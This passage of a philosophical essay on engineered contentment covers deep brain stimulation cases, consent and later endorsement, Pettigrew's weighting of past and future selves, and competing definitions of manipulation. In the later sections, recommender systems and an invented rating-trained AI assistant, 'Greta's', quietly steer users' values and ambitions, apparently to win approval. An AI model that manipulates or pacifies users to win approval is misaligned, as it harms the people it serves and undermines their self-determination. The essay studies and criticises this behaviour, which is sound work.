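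The pill is a harder test. The carpenter might read everything about it, think it over for a month and start taking it. He would still believe that work should be useful and know that nobody needs his, but this would no longer ruin his mornings. He would meet both of Sumner's conditions, so Sumner would say that his life is going well. That seems right to me only if he can still become discontented when something goes wrong.

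A strong enough pill would defeat the requirement that happiness be informed. Sumner's test is whether learning the truth would change a person's verdict on his life, and a man whom no news can upset would always pass. He could hear that his brother had died and stay calm. Knowing all the facts protects him only if they can still affect how he feels. Nozick wrote in 1989 that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", but this man would be happy whatever his life was like.

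Sumner's requirement that happiness be autonomous also has a gap. An official might slip the pill into the carpenter's food and tell him a year later, by which time he doesn't mind. The pill has changed his feelings but not his standards, so on a narrow reading of the requirement his happiness is still his own. A wider reading would exclude any happiness that someone else caused without his agreement, including the pleasure of a surprise party. To distinguish the official from friends who throw such a party, Sumner needs to say which kinds of influence are wrongful.

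Requiring feelings to fit the facts can also be too strict. Some people are cheerful by temperament and would get over losing a trade within two weeks. Nobody thinks their happiness is fake, although they may feel the same about the loss as the carpenter does on a mild dose. If his contentment counts for less than theirs, the reason must be how he came by it or who can take it away, and Nozick's experience machine does not help settle that.

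The tank gives good reason to think that a carpenter who ticks "very satisfied" may still lack something he would want for himself, but it does not settle how much contentment would make up for that lack. Nozick excluded extreme misery from the comparison and did not object to using the machine temporarily, so even someone who shares his view could recommend the pill to a man in despair. But an official who wanted to give the pill to everyone without work could not appeal to the 53 per cent, because they were choosing for themselves and free to say no.

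## A brain-stimulation patient and consent that depends on the treatment

The carpenter is invented, but doctors in the Netherlands once had to ask a real patient to choose between two states of mind. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, he had begun deep brain stimulation. Surgeons put electrodes into his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. A battery-driven device in the chest sends current to the electrodes, and doctors can adjust the device or switch it off from outside the body.

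With the stimulation on, he could move, but he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting gave him both mobility and a normal mood. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

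That left two places where he could live. In a nursing home he would have a clear mind but hardly be able to use his body. On a long-stay psychiatric ward he would be manic, but he could move about and manage everyday tasks. The doctors relied on what he said with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent to decide only then. He chose the ward and was then legally committed.

The doctors had no better time to ask him, but it was hardly a neutral one, because he was bedridden and only the stimulator could get him out of bed. The philosopher Walter Glannon considers this worry in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*. He replies that the man showed no obvious emotional impairment when he decided, and that even slight depression or a feeling of desperation would not by itself have made him incompetent. That seems right, because if desperation made consent invalid, the people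 with the most to gain from a treatment could never agree to it.

Other people would have chosen differently. Glannon mentions Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end because he wanted to think clearly. On Glannon's reading, the Dutch patient did not want the mania either, but accepted it as a side effect of the treatment that let him move. According to *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more himself with the stimulator on, but this is her interpretation and is not based on anything he said.

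### A little happier

Another patient, a German man of 33 with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, did want the change of mood. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes his visit to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. While the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages, the man rated his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At one volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts his happiness was 10 and his anxiety had vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on three volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales.

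The next day, before going home, he asked for more. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and discussed the case in a 2012 paper written with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins.

They objected because nobody had shown that raising the man's mood with an electrode would benefit him, and because the treatment was expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. They did not think that raising someone's mood this way was necessarily unethical. Synofzik also told the man that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall, so that they can experience good events as good. Doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic settings because a patient asks, just as they don't let patients calibrate their own pacemakers.

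The comparison with pacemakers is weak. As Nautilus points out, few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. This patient also had at least a slight idea of what he was asking for, because he had felt four volts the day before. A better reason for caution comes from a case published in 1986. An American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a control she could work herself. She found that high settings gave her erotic pleasure and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family eventually urged her to get help.

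Her story shows that a patient's continuing wish for stimulation can be a very poor guide to when it should stop. It does not show that the German patient, who wanted a small adjustment for a few weeks, would have ended up like her. He accepted the refusal, came back for check-ups for a short time and then disappeared. He may have found a doctor who would turn up the stimulation.

### Before, during and afterwards

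A person can say yes to a change at three different times. Consent comes before the change, when it has not yet affected him. Approval comes while the treatment is working on him. Endorsement comes afterwards, when he looks back and is glad it happened.

The Dutch patient consented. The woman with the button expressed approval all day, but it counted for little because the stimulation produced it. The German patient's request was partly consent and partly approval, because he was already receiving stimulation when he asked for more, though at a setting that left his mood ordinary.

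Endorsement after the treatment is harder to classify, because the change may or may not have worn off. If somebody turned the Dutch patient's stimulator down after a year, he could judge his time on the ward with the same clear mind he had when he chose it. But a man who has acquired a lasting passion for television can only judge the treatment while he still has that passion.

Even when a treatment is reversible, a patient may want different things with it on and off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes an invented Parkinson's patient, Ruth, who also has bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would ease her symptoms but leave the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She understands the facts and can weigh them in both states, so the Dutch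 doctors' solution of asking the patient when competent doesn't determine which preference to follow.

Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors should offer to ask such a patient twice, once in each state. If her answers differ, the doctors could follow the answer she gave in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider, or redesign the operations on offer until she chooses the same one in both states. But her usual state may change after the operation, her latest and earliest answers may depend on the stimulator's setting at the time, and there may be no other operation to offer.

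Showing her the other reasons is the most thorough method, but she has to read them in one state or the other. Meier and D'Sa admit that if she still disagrees with herself after a second switch, she has no neutral point of view from which to decide. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017) instead ties authenticity to a person's values over time. That might help Ruth, who in both states presumably wants to live and differs mainly in how much risk she can face, but it helps less when the treatment has changed the values themselves.

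### Endorsement that the treatment produces

Nudges steer people's choices by changing how the options appear without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steered would judge themselves better off as a result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains a problem for this test that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised together. If a government nudges someone who prefers to be childless into adopting, he will probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge then passes the test, but only because it changed the values by which he judges it.

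The objection can be made more general:

1. A treatment that relieves someone's misery, if it succeeds, leaves him glad that he had it.
2. An indoctrination, if it succeeds, also leaves him glad, because gladness is part of what it instils.
3. Evidence that we would expect equally in both cases cannot tell us which one has happened.
4. So his endorsement alone cannot justify what somebody did to him.

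Suppose an inspector thinks a clinic is equally likely to be healing its patients or indoctrinating them, and that either kind of clinic would leave 95 in 100 patients content with what it did. If she interviews a contented patient, the chance that the clinic heals people stays at 50 per cent. If an indoctrinating clinic would satisfy only 40 in 100, the same interview would raise that chance to about 70 per cent (95 out of 135). A patient's endorsement is therefore good evidence that the clinic isn't a clumsy manipulator, but it becomes weaker evidence of healing as manipulators improve. The same problem arises in judging a government that changes a whole population, or an AI system trained to win its users' approval.

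Endorsed changes can still be good. Schools usually produce people who are glad they can read, and that doesn't make literacy suspect. But we also have other reasons to value reading, which a clinic lacks if its only evidence for a treatment is its patients' gratitude. Patients can also be grateful for a treatment that fails medically. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy with brain stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms.

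Requiring consent beforehand as well would rule out the nudge towards adoption. But Pettigrew argues that even approval both before and after a choice can mislead. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value almost everything less, rating parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. This person wants to adopt beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, yet they end up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

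In most cases of engineered contentment, like the carpenter's, the person refuses the change beforehand and is grateful for it afterwards. We need a reason to give one of these judgments more weight than the other.

### Old desires, unknown outcomes and new values

One possible reason is that the refusal came first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether a desire keeps any authority after we have lost it. His example is a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wishes to write. Most people would say he has no reason to start a poem for his younger self's sake, especially if he now thinks poetry less important. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives a similar example. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and on the same day she receives an invitation to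 join a band and an offer from a university. Hardly anyone would tell her to join the band out of loyalty to her former self.

If old desires simply lapse, the carpenter's refusal lapses as soon as the treatment works, and anyone who wants to overrule him need only be quick. That proves too much. The poet changed his mind, or at least nobody changed it for him. If he gave up poetry because he came to think he had overrated it, his old desire rested on a judgement that he now rejects. The carpenter has not discovered any mistake about staircases. His desire stopped because somebody stopped it, and this gives him no reason to think it was wrong. (Blandine's is an awkward case, since her values changed suddenly and Pettigrew does not say that she had a reason.)

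One could also discount the carpenter's refusal because he didn't know what he was refusing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that change what people care about and that they cannot fully understand beforehand. Her best-known real-life example is having a child. Someone without children cannot work out how good life as a parent would be for her, and parents can tell her only how it was for them. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

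By this standard, the Dutch patient was unusually well informed. He had lived with both mania and paralysing symptoms, and Meier and D'Sa say that stimulation of most brain areas is not known to affect memory. The carpenter has never felt a passion for television, so his refusal may rest on a poor understanding of what it would be like. That gives him a reason to doubt his answer, but it doesn't permit anyone else to replace it. And a person who wants to discover who they would become could join a cult for that reason as easily as have a child.

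In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how people acquire new values by working towards values they do not yet fully have. They dimly see that something is worth caring about, and act on that partial view while admitting it is inadequate. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, fits this description. He values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to be a little more frivolous. His friend Gail has the balance about right, and he expects that if he spends time with her, his preferences will slowly come to match hers.

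If Giang succeeds, he can later explain the change as something he did. He took steps, he could have stopped after any of them, and each one gave him a better idea of where he was going. A carpenter who wakes up loving television can't explain the change this way. Callard's account therefore gives more weight to some people's later approval than to others', which neither Parfit's question nor Paul's advice does.

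Aspiration can still go wrong. A recruit to a cult may study its books every night and feel that he is growing into values he had only glimpsed. His effort is real, but the cult's leaders chose its direction by controlling what he glimpsed. Callard's account is also of little use in the cases of the two brain-stimulation patients. The German patient wanted a feeling from his stimulator, much as people want relief from a painkiller, and it would be odd to insist that he earn it.

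### Pettigrew's weights

Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol who spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, compares a person's past, present and future selves to the citizens of a state. The present self chooses for all of them, and should give each a share of the decision rather than let one self's values settle it. In the simplest version of his rule, the chooser gives each self a weight, with the weights summing to one, then multiplies the value each self puts on a possible life by that self's weight and adds up the results.

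In his example of the happy parent, a man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. If he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Childlessness scores 12 whatever the weights, because his values would not change if he stayed childless. So he should adopt, although at present he would rather not. For the man who values parenthood at 128 now but would value it at only 12 afterwards, the same weights give ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Childlessness scores 120, so he should stay childless, although at present he would rather adopt. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew proposes that a nudge is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after the nudge.

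The carpenter can use the same rule, with invented numbers. He values his present life, in which he minds having no work, at 12, and would still do so later without the treatment. He now values a life of devoted television watching at 4, but would value it at 28 after the treatment. If *w* is the weight he gives his later self, the treated life scores 4 × (1 − *w*) + 28 × *w*, or 4 + 24*w*.

| Weight on the later self | Treated life | Untreated life | Verdict |
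|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 10 | 12 | Refuse |
| ⅓ | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| ½ | 16 | 12 | Accept |

He knows the same facts and has the same values in every row, and only the weights differ. Pettigrew sets only loose limits on the weights. A person normally has to give every self some weight, and may have to give more to a past self who made sacrifices for him or to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. He may ignore a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. He may also give less weight to a self in whom he hardly recognises himself, but doesn't have to. A carpenter who finds the devoted viewer alien can therefore give him a weight of a quarter and refuse, and one who feels some sympathy can give him a half and accept.

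Giving every year of his life the same weight has an odd result, although it sounds fairer. Suppose he has the treatment at 55 and lives to 80, and pretend that he has cared about staircases since birth. The later self gets 25/80 of the weight, the treated life scores 11.5, and he should refuse. If he lives to 85, it scores about 12.5 and he should accept, so five more years of television would be enough to justify the treatment.

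Whoever designs the treatment can also influence the result. If a stronger version made him value his new life at 100, it would score 28 even if his later self's view had a weight of only a quarter. With any fixed weight above zero, the treatment wins if the later self is enthusiastic enough. At a weight of one in a hundred, it wins once he values his new life at more than 804. There may be a limit to how much anyone can value a life, and the carpenter and the devoted viewer may not measure value on the same scale. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to that difficulty. Even so, a method that adds up satisfaction will tend to favour people who can produce it in others.

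In Pettigrew's comparison, this is like a government that wins a vote by bringing in new citizens it has trained to support it. The obvious fix is to give no weight to a self that somebody else created to win the argument. That would exclude the devoted viewer but count the happy parent, at least if nobody pushed the parent to adopt. But we can apply this fix only if we already know which changes are illegitimate, and the weights were supposed to help us find that out.

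An outsider can't easily do the sum for somebody else either. A nudger would have to learn a person's weights from what he says and how he has chosen before, and Pettigrew accepts that many people have never settled them. The carpenter may have no idea how much he owes to a version of himself who loves television. An official who chooses that weight for him is making the decision herself, however carefully she adds up the rest. The method is more useful to someone deciding about his own life, because it stops him from ignoring the people he used to be or may become.

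### Binding a later self

An advance directive deals with the conflict by letting the earlier person decide. A competent patient states which treatments he would want or refuse if he could no longer make decisions, usually because of dementia. Glannon compares the Dutch patient's choice to such a directive, but notes that dementia removes competence slowly and permanently, while the stimulator removed it at once and the doctors could restore it by switching off the current.

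The second difference matters more. By choosing the ward, the patient unintentionally gave up the ability to change his mind. Glannon therefore argues that the doctors should later offer to stop the stimulation and ask him again, but that they would have to respect a competent refusal of these checks. This last step is harder to accept. To avoid a spell in bed, the patient would be giving up the only chance to reconsider, on behalf of a manic self who could not get it back. It might be fairer to let him refuse any particular check but not all of them in advance.

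Parfit gives an example of a promise that binds a later self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He expects to lose his ideals as he gets older, so he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks. She may well feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from her promise. Some will disagree, because the older man will have to live without the land and may know more about farming than he did when he signed.

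A carpenter who feared treatment could write a similar document, telling his brother to have the treatment reversed if he is ever found happily watching television for ten hours a day. Following those instructions would mean making a contented man miserable about staircases again, against his will. Respect for his earlier wishes seems to require this, but kindness to the man he is now seems to rule it out. Glannon uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a person's interest in how his life feels and his interest in the values and commitments he wants it to express. Glannon lets the first interest outweigh the second in the Dutch case, but that patient had made the same choice himself while competent, whereas the carpenter chose the opposite.

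The law would probably not help him. As Meier and D'Sa explain, when a patient has capacity, his most recent decision overrides any earlier one. In England and Wales, he has capacity if he can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The Dutch patient lost this capacity to mania, so his earlier choice could stand. The treated carpenter would still have capacity despite his passion for television, so he could read and understand his own directive, explain why he no longer agreed with it, and revoke it.

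## Three ways to come to love jazz, and where manipulation begins

A treated carpenter who revokes his own directive has changed his mind, but whether anyone should respect his new wishes may depend on how he came to have them. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI and philosophy, judges changes in values this way in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays, and in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper. She argues that people's values change throughout their lives, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly influence them. Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

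Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert a friend has taken him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts. At first his attention wanders, but he eventually comes to love the music as much as his friend does.

Elsa has no interest in jazz until she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love jazz, and Elsa comes to love it too.

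Finley has no opinion about jazz. A recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about how wonderful it is, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

The example works because loving jazz is harmless. If the cult had taught Elsa to hate her neighbours, we could object to the hatred itself. But all three people end up with the same taste, so if something went wrong for Elsa but not for Daniel, it must lie in how she acquired it. Nussbaum's test depends only on what a preference is for, so it would give the same result for all three.

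### Who can stop the change?

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate if it happened through an acceptable process, whatever the new values are. She takes the word from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, even if its policies are poor. She suggests the main requirement is self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it.

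Daniel passes easily. He had a faint idea of what he was looking for, as in Callard's account of aspiration, and he could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave or to doubt what it taught her.

Finley's case is harder to judge, and Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody lied to Finley or threatened them, and they could close the app whenever they liked. But they never set out to learn about jazz, and the company had designed the algorithm mainly to make money. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder for users to stop and ask whether they want to watch so much.

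That seems right, but we could learn more. Finley's case is closer to Daniel's if they turn off the recommendations for a month and still go to concerts, and closer to Elsa's if they have tried three times to watch less and failed.

A change can meet one part of the test without meeting the other. Many people came to love their favorite music because an older sister played it in the next room. They didn't direct that change, yet nobody thinks their taste is illegitimate. Being able to stop a change seems to matter more than having started it.

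Some good changes are also hard to stop halfway. An alcoholic may ask a clinic not to let her out for a month because she knows she will beg to leave on the third day. Ammann could say that the woman directs this change by choosing the clinic, but that answer becomes weaker the longer the clinic may hold her. Ammann accepts that her test will sometimes forbid changes many people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world oppose war at the press of a button. She thinks giving up the test would be riskier.

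### An assistant that keeps people as they are

Ammann thinks it would also be a mistake to build AI systems that, for safety's sake, leave people's values alone, because AI can do harm by preventing legitimate changes. A perfectly obedient assistant that knew Daniel disliked jazz would never have suggested another concert. Ammann compares this with a society that stops people from pursuing new values, which would be authoritarian even if it let everyone live by the values they already had.

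Nobody has to intend this. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. People notice what they value, so a student who values learning notices interesting questions. Once her school sums up learning in a grade average, she focuses more on whatever raises the average and less on everything else. Curiosity does not raise it much, so she may stop noticing curiosity, and then she is unlikely to discover that the average left something out.

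AI systems could make this worse by pursuing a fixed measure more thoroughly than people do. A recruiter reading applications may come across an odd candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong sort of person. A program that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria will reliably reject that candidate, so nobody at the firm will learn from the application. Ammann's other example is George, who asks an assistant to suggest a hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that match what he already likes, he may enjoy them all and never find one that surprises him.

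This part of her case rests on plausible examples, and Ammann does not claim that measuring a value always narrows it. An assistant could also be built to suggest unfamiliar things, and George could ask for them. But her point matters for idle lives because the problem she describes can arise without anyone altering a desire. An assistant that knows the carpenter likes wood and television may never suggest that he keep bees or teach. He could then spend twenty years doing little while it serves the tastes he had at fifty-five.

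### What makes an influence manipulative

Nearly everyone would agree that the cult manipulated Elsa. People disagree about Finley's case, partly because philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. They usually place it between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option.

On one influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote a definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who say that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited uses of AI include an example that fits this account well, an advertising system that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them more expensive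 products when they are most likely to buy. Customers can't resist an influence they don't know about, and telling them about it would remove much of its effect.

But some manipulation happens openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) mentions guilt trips. Suppose a mother sighs that she will spend Christmas alone again. Her son knows what she is doing, how it works and what it will make him do, and he still books the train. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) agrees. I think they are right. If manipulation had to be hidden, a company could avoid the charge by warning users that its assistant may make them care less about their work, although a warning does little for someone who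 already depends on the assistant.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator himself considers mistaken or inappropriate. Carroll and colleagues give a good example, though they use it to make a different point. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about several recent crashes. Everything I say is true, but I am trying to make you more frightened than the facts justify.

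Noggle's account has trouble with sincere people. Suppose the cult member who drugs Elsa truly believes that everyone ought to love jazz. By his own standards he is correcting a fault in her, so Noggle's account implies that he is not manipulating her, which is hard to accept. We could judge him by the correct standards instead, but then we would have to know what Elsa ought to love before we could tell whether he manipulated her. Ammann's approach was meant to avoid that question.

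Michael Klenk, another philosopher, sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it helps the other person see what reasons they have. He may be open about it and mean no harm. This describes many recommendation algorithms well. Carroll and colleagues imagine one that leads users into a long video series because people who have watched six episodes feel they should finish it. The algorithm selects whatever keeps them watching, regardless of whether the seventh episode is worth their time.

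Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. A dentist who shows films on the ceiling to calm her patients chooses the films because they work, and they give the patients no reason to be calm about the drilling. Yet she clearly does not wrong her patients. Klenk could reply that some manipulation is harmless, but then calling something manipulation no longer settles whether it is wrong.

Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudges, argues in his book *Manipulation* (2025) for a right not to be manipulated, and applies the idea to algorithms and AI. According to Franklin and colleagues, he considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A subscription that takes one click to start and half an hour to cancel is a clear case, because the company relies on customers putting off the decision. But photographs of diseased lungs on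 cigarette packets work through disgust more than reflection, and few people think smokers are wronged by them.

Probably no single definition of manipulation covers every case. The word may refer to several ways of mistreating someone's judgement, including hiding things from them, misleading them, wearing down their judgement and not caring about it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

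These accounts were developed for people and are hard to apply to AI systems, because it is unclear whether a program can intend anything. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe four features that a definition might use and the difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would raise its score in training. Such an incentive can arise without anyone planning it, but the system may never find the strategy that its training would reward. A program with random settings might also produce manipulative sentences by chance, without any incentive.

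The researchers use "intent" without claiming that the system has a mind. They discuss a definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can detect the result, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would include accidents, such as a single bad reply that a system produced while trying things out. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, especially in language models, whose predictions about the world are hard to find among billions of numbers.

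Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably essential to manipulation. They reason that someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and does not agree has been coerced. The son with the guilty conscience fits neither description, because he doesn't welcome the pressure but is still free to stay at home. Covertness is also hard to test, because asking people whether a program changed them in a particular way can prompt them to say yes.

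To judge harm, we have to compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. We can't simply compare Finley with their earlier self, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how people's tastes would have shifted without the system. But "without the system" could mean random videos, the newest videos, a rival company's choices or no videos at all. With random videos, Finley might never have discovered jazz. With no videos, they might have gone out more and heard a band in a pub. Choosing between these comparisons partly means deciding what a normal life is like.

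Counting all deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also make a program that teaches mathematics manipulative. To be useful, such a program has to change what students believe, and it orders the exercises for that purpose.

### Asking people how they want to change

Students who sign up for a mathematics course want it to change them, which suggests asking people how they are willing to be changed. Franklin and colleagues call these wishes preference-change preferences. The carpenter has one if he would let a friend, but not a hypnotist, interest him in old films. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. He might still object if his phone taught him to like them by slipping pictures of mushrooms between his messages.

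Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, and ask for consent before making it. Film ratings are a rough precedent, although they warn viewers about a film's content, not its effects on them. Finley might see a message that people who start this series often end up watching jazz videos for two hours a day, and then decide whether to begin. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and that platforms could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that a platform's interests may conflict with its users' answers. For example, users might want to halve their time on a platform that earns more from advertising the longer they stay.

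Such wishes also vary in strength. A man may faintly wish he liked opera and still want to hear pop songs on his way home. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

A more serious problem is that preference-change preferences can change too. Suppose Finley at first objects to algorithms shaping their taste, but stops minding after several months of videos about how well algorithms understand us. The system now has their permission to shape their taste however it likes. We could ask how Finley wanted their views about algorithms to change, but the system could have shaped those wishes too, and the same problem arises at every further level. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their proposal this way, and that nobody knows how easy it would be.

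They point out that such higher-level wishes are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change that wish. This stability is less reassuring when the influence comes from a system that has talked to someone every day for years than when it comes from a burger bar.

One way to stop the regress is for the system to follow the wishes Finley had before they opened the app, which it could not have influenced. But this would hold Finley to their earlier wishes, as the carpenter's directive would have done, and people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds about technology. It would also cause Ammann's second kind of harm, because Finley could no longer change in ways they had once ruled out.

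I think a better answer is to check what Finley can do, as well as what they want. However a system has shaped their wishes, they can try putting the app away for a month, and they and their friends can see whether they manage it. This does not fully solve the problem, because someone may never want to try. But it gives us some evidence other than Finley's approval.

### What about parents and schools?

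Parents and teachers change children's values all the time without their consent. Parents teaching a four-year-old to share praise her when she does it, read her stories about generous characters and don't mention that selfish people sometimes get rich. If changing someone's values without consent is always wrong, then teaching a child to share in this way is wrong too.

The objection refutes the rule that value change always requires consent, but it does not show that consent never matters. A small child has few settled values to consult, and somebody has to teach her something, as Skinner's Frazier would point out. Her parents judge for her because she cannot yet do so herself, whereas a company that reshapes an adult's values bypasses the adult's own judgement.

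Good education also tends to make its own influence easier to escape. A girl who learns to read at a religious school can later read the atheists. Ammann says she still has to test her account on parenting and education, and a natural extension would be to ask whether a child becomes more able to question and redirect what adults teach her. A cult that taught children to read but made them terrified of outside books would fail this test, but a strict school could pass if its pupils can think for themselves and leave at eighteen.

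Ordinary families would only partly pass, because no one raises a child to be equally at home in every religion. But most children have grandparents, teachers and friends who disagree with their parents, so they can compare views. If millions of people confided mainly in the same AI system, they would have less of this protection.

Adults can choose to be educated too, and the mathematics program does nothing wrong by changing the beliefs of those who sign up. A company that defended a soothing assistant as a kind of education would have to show that its users were getting better at judging what the assistant told them, not just that they were happy.

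### A cook who stops wanting a restaurant

Greta, an invented fourth person, cooks in a hotel and wants to open a restaurant. Every evening she tells an AI assistant about her day. When a bank refuses her a loan, the assistant replies that she has already done a lot, that rest matters and that many successful people are unhappy. All of this is true. The company trains the assistant partly on users' ratings, and Greta gives her highest ratings to the conversations that leave her calm. Nobody at the company has thought about her restaurant. After eighteen months she is content and has stopped looking at premises.

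| Test | What counts most in Greta's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination (Ammann) | She never set out to want less, but she could stop talking to the assistant | Unclear |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | She doesn't notice the effect on her ambition, but nobody intends it | Probably not manipulation |
| Open influence (Benn and Lazar) | Noticing the effect would not by itself clear the company | Leaves it open |
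| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Nobody is trying to make her feel anything they think inappropriate | Not manipulation |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Training favoured replies that earned high ratings, whatever reasons she had | Manipulation |
| Reflective choice (Sunstein) | She never considered whether to give up the restaurant | Probably manipulation |
| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive likely, some covertness, intent and harm uncertain | Unclear |
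| Preference-change preferences | Nobody asked her, and she would probably have refused | Objectionable |
| Education | She has had less practice at judging her own plans | Objectionable |

On accounts that require someone to intend the manipulation, nobody manipulated her, because the company only wanted good ratings. Accounts based on how she was treated give more grounds for objection. This matters for engineered contentment because an optimising system could pacify a great many people without anyone deciding to do it.

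We might still hesitate to blame the assistant for comforting Greta as a kind friend would, but a friend who had done so for a year might also ask what had happened to the restaurant. She would remember what Greta was like before, and she might get tired of hearing about the hotel. A system trained only on the rating of each evening's conversation isn't rewarded for raising an awkward subject that might help Greta next year.

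We could also test for intent by changing the situation. Suppose Greta starts giving higher ratings to evenings when she works on her business plan. If the assistant begins to help with the plan, it was following her ratings and had no particular tendency to keep her away from the restaurant. If it finds new ways to keep her calm and at home, that looks more like intent in the sense Carroll and colleagues describe, since a planning system tends to adapt when its usual method stops working.

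None of this shows that Greta ought to want a restaurant. Perhaps her father praised her only when she won things, and her ambition came from a process no better than the assistant's. People also give up ambitions for good reasons, and an assistant that reminded her of the restaurant every morning would be obstructing a legitimate change. A simple improvement would be to show her, every month or so, what she used to say she wanted and ask whether she still wants it. Her answer would be most informative in the early months, while both lives still appeal to her. After eighteen months, she may say no because of the influence she is being asked to judge.

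### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to deal with manipulation by AI. The draft prohibited AI systems that used subliminal techniques, such as images too brief to notice, or that exploited vulnerabilities due to age or disability, if this led to physical or psychological harm. Cohen (2023) thought it was right to target hidden influence and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but ill-designed to deal with manipulative AI. The version adopted in 2024 is broader. Article 5, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains a ban with four conditions:

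1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
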